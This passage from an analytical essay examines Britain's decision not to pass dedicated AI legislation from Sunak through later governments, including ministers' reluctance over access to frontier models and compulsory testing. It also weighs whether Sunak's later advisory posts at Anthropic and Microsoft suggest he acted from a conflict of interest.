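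### The decision not to legislate

Gill thought that Sunak's decision to wait before legislating might frustrate people worried about present harms but would keep policy flexible.

Three years later Britain still had no dedicated AI law. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive legislation. The government replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing regulators, much as Sunak's white paper had. Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that common international principles should come first. He had set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

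Shortly after receiving a letter from the institute, Burnham warned that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could start to cause significant harm, as Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. The head of MI6 wanted testing before release to become the norm.

By then the government was holding back from legislation partly to protect its means of learning more about AI, whereas in 2023 it had held back because it knew too little. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that the danger of legislating was that Britain might lose access to frontier models. He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. Officials feared that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country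 could pass'*.

This is the best evidence that the voluntary approach was weak. That approach gave Britain a useful institute, but as the institute becomes more useful, a government has more to lose by offending the companies that supply it. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, answered that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Some evidence supports Reynolds's concern. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cited research finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. The EU has a comprehensive AI law and Britain does not, yet the gap between them is only four percentage points. The figures do not isolate the effect of that law or show what would happen if Britain passed a narrower one.

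Ministers also sought powers over AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. On 19 October 2026 they tabled an amendment that, as Smith read it, would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. The power would apply to a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Smith objected that Parliament would have little time to examine the clause. Much of the detail was left to later secondary legislation and consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government called compulsory testing counter-productive in December, but the amendment it tabled in October might let it require some testing.

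Sunak's decision looks reasonable as a temporary measure, because in November 2023 the institute had only just opened and the state had little experience of testing these models. It is harder to defend as a permanent policy, but he left office eight months after the summit, and his successors made the later choices.

### Sunak's jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft

In October 2025, fifteen months after leaving Downing Street and while still an MP, Sunak announced that he had become a senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. Both companies had taken part in his testing agreement at Bletchley. He said he wanted to help them ensure that AI improved people's lives, and that he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a numeracy charity he had founded with his wife (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

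Former ministers had to seek advice on such jobs from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). In its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak's Anthropic post, the committee considered both his decisions in office and the information and influence he might offer the company. He was to give strategic advice on economic and geopolitical trends, and was not to lobby the British government for the two companies for two years, according to PYMNTS.

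The committee saw no suggestion that Sunak had acted in office "in expectation of this role". IBTimes UK reported that the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic. These findings clear him of doing the company a particular favour. They are weaker evidence about decisions that suited the whole industry, such as declining to legislate, and no committee could check what he privately hoped for.

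The jobs are weak evidence of motive, because a sincere enthusiast might well have ended up in them too. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone in 2023 thought it equally likely that Sunak was or was not seeking such work, and gave him a 60% chance of getting it if he was and a 40% chance if he was simply interested in AI. News of the appointments should then raise that person's suspicion from 50% to 60%. The two chances are fairly close because a former prime minister who knows the subject is about as useful to an AI company whatever his reasons for learning it.

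Sunak also had other options. He joined Goldman Sachs as a senior adviser in July 2025, according to ACOBA, and as a former investment banker he probably did not need an AI summit to get that job. Giving away his pay counts against a financial motive but not against a wish for influence or standing.

The first of the New European's two articles correctly predicted that Sunak would work for American technology companies. The second was right that Musk would not reward Sunak's admiration with a job, but wrong that this admiration would put off other AI companies.

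The appointments raise a problem whether or not Sunak was sincere, because ministers who decide how strictly to treat an industry know that it may employ them later. In a September 2026 letter published by the UK Parliament, MPs raised a similar concern about Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit as one of Sunak's representatives and had since taken a global lobbying role. They also asked ministers whether voluntary commitments from frontier AI companies were still sufficient.
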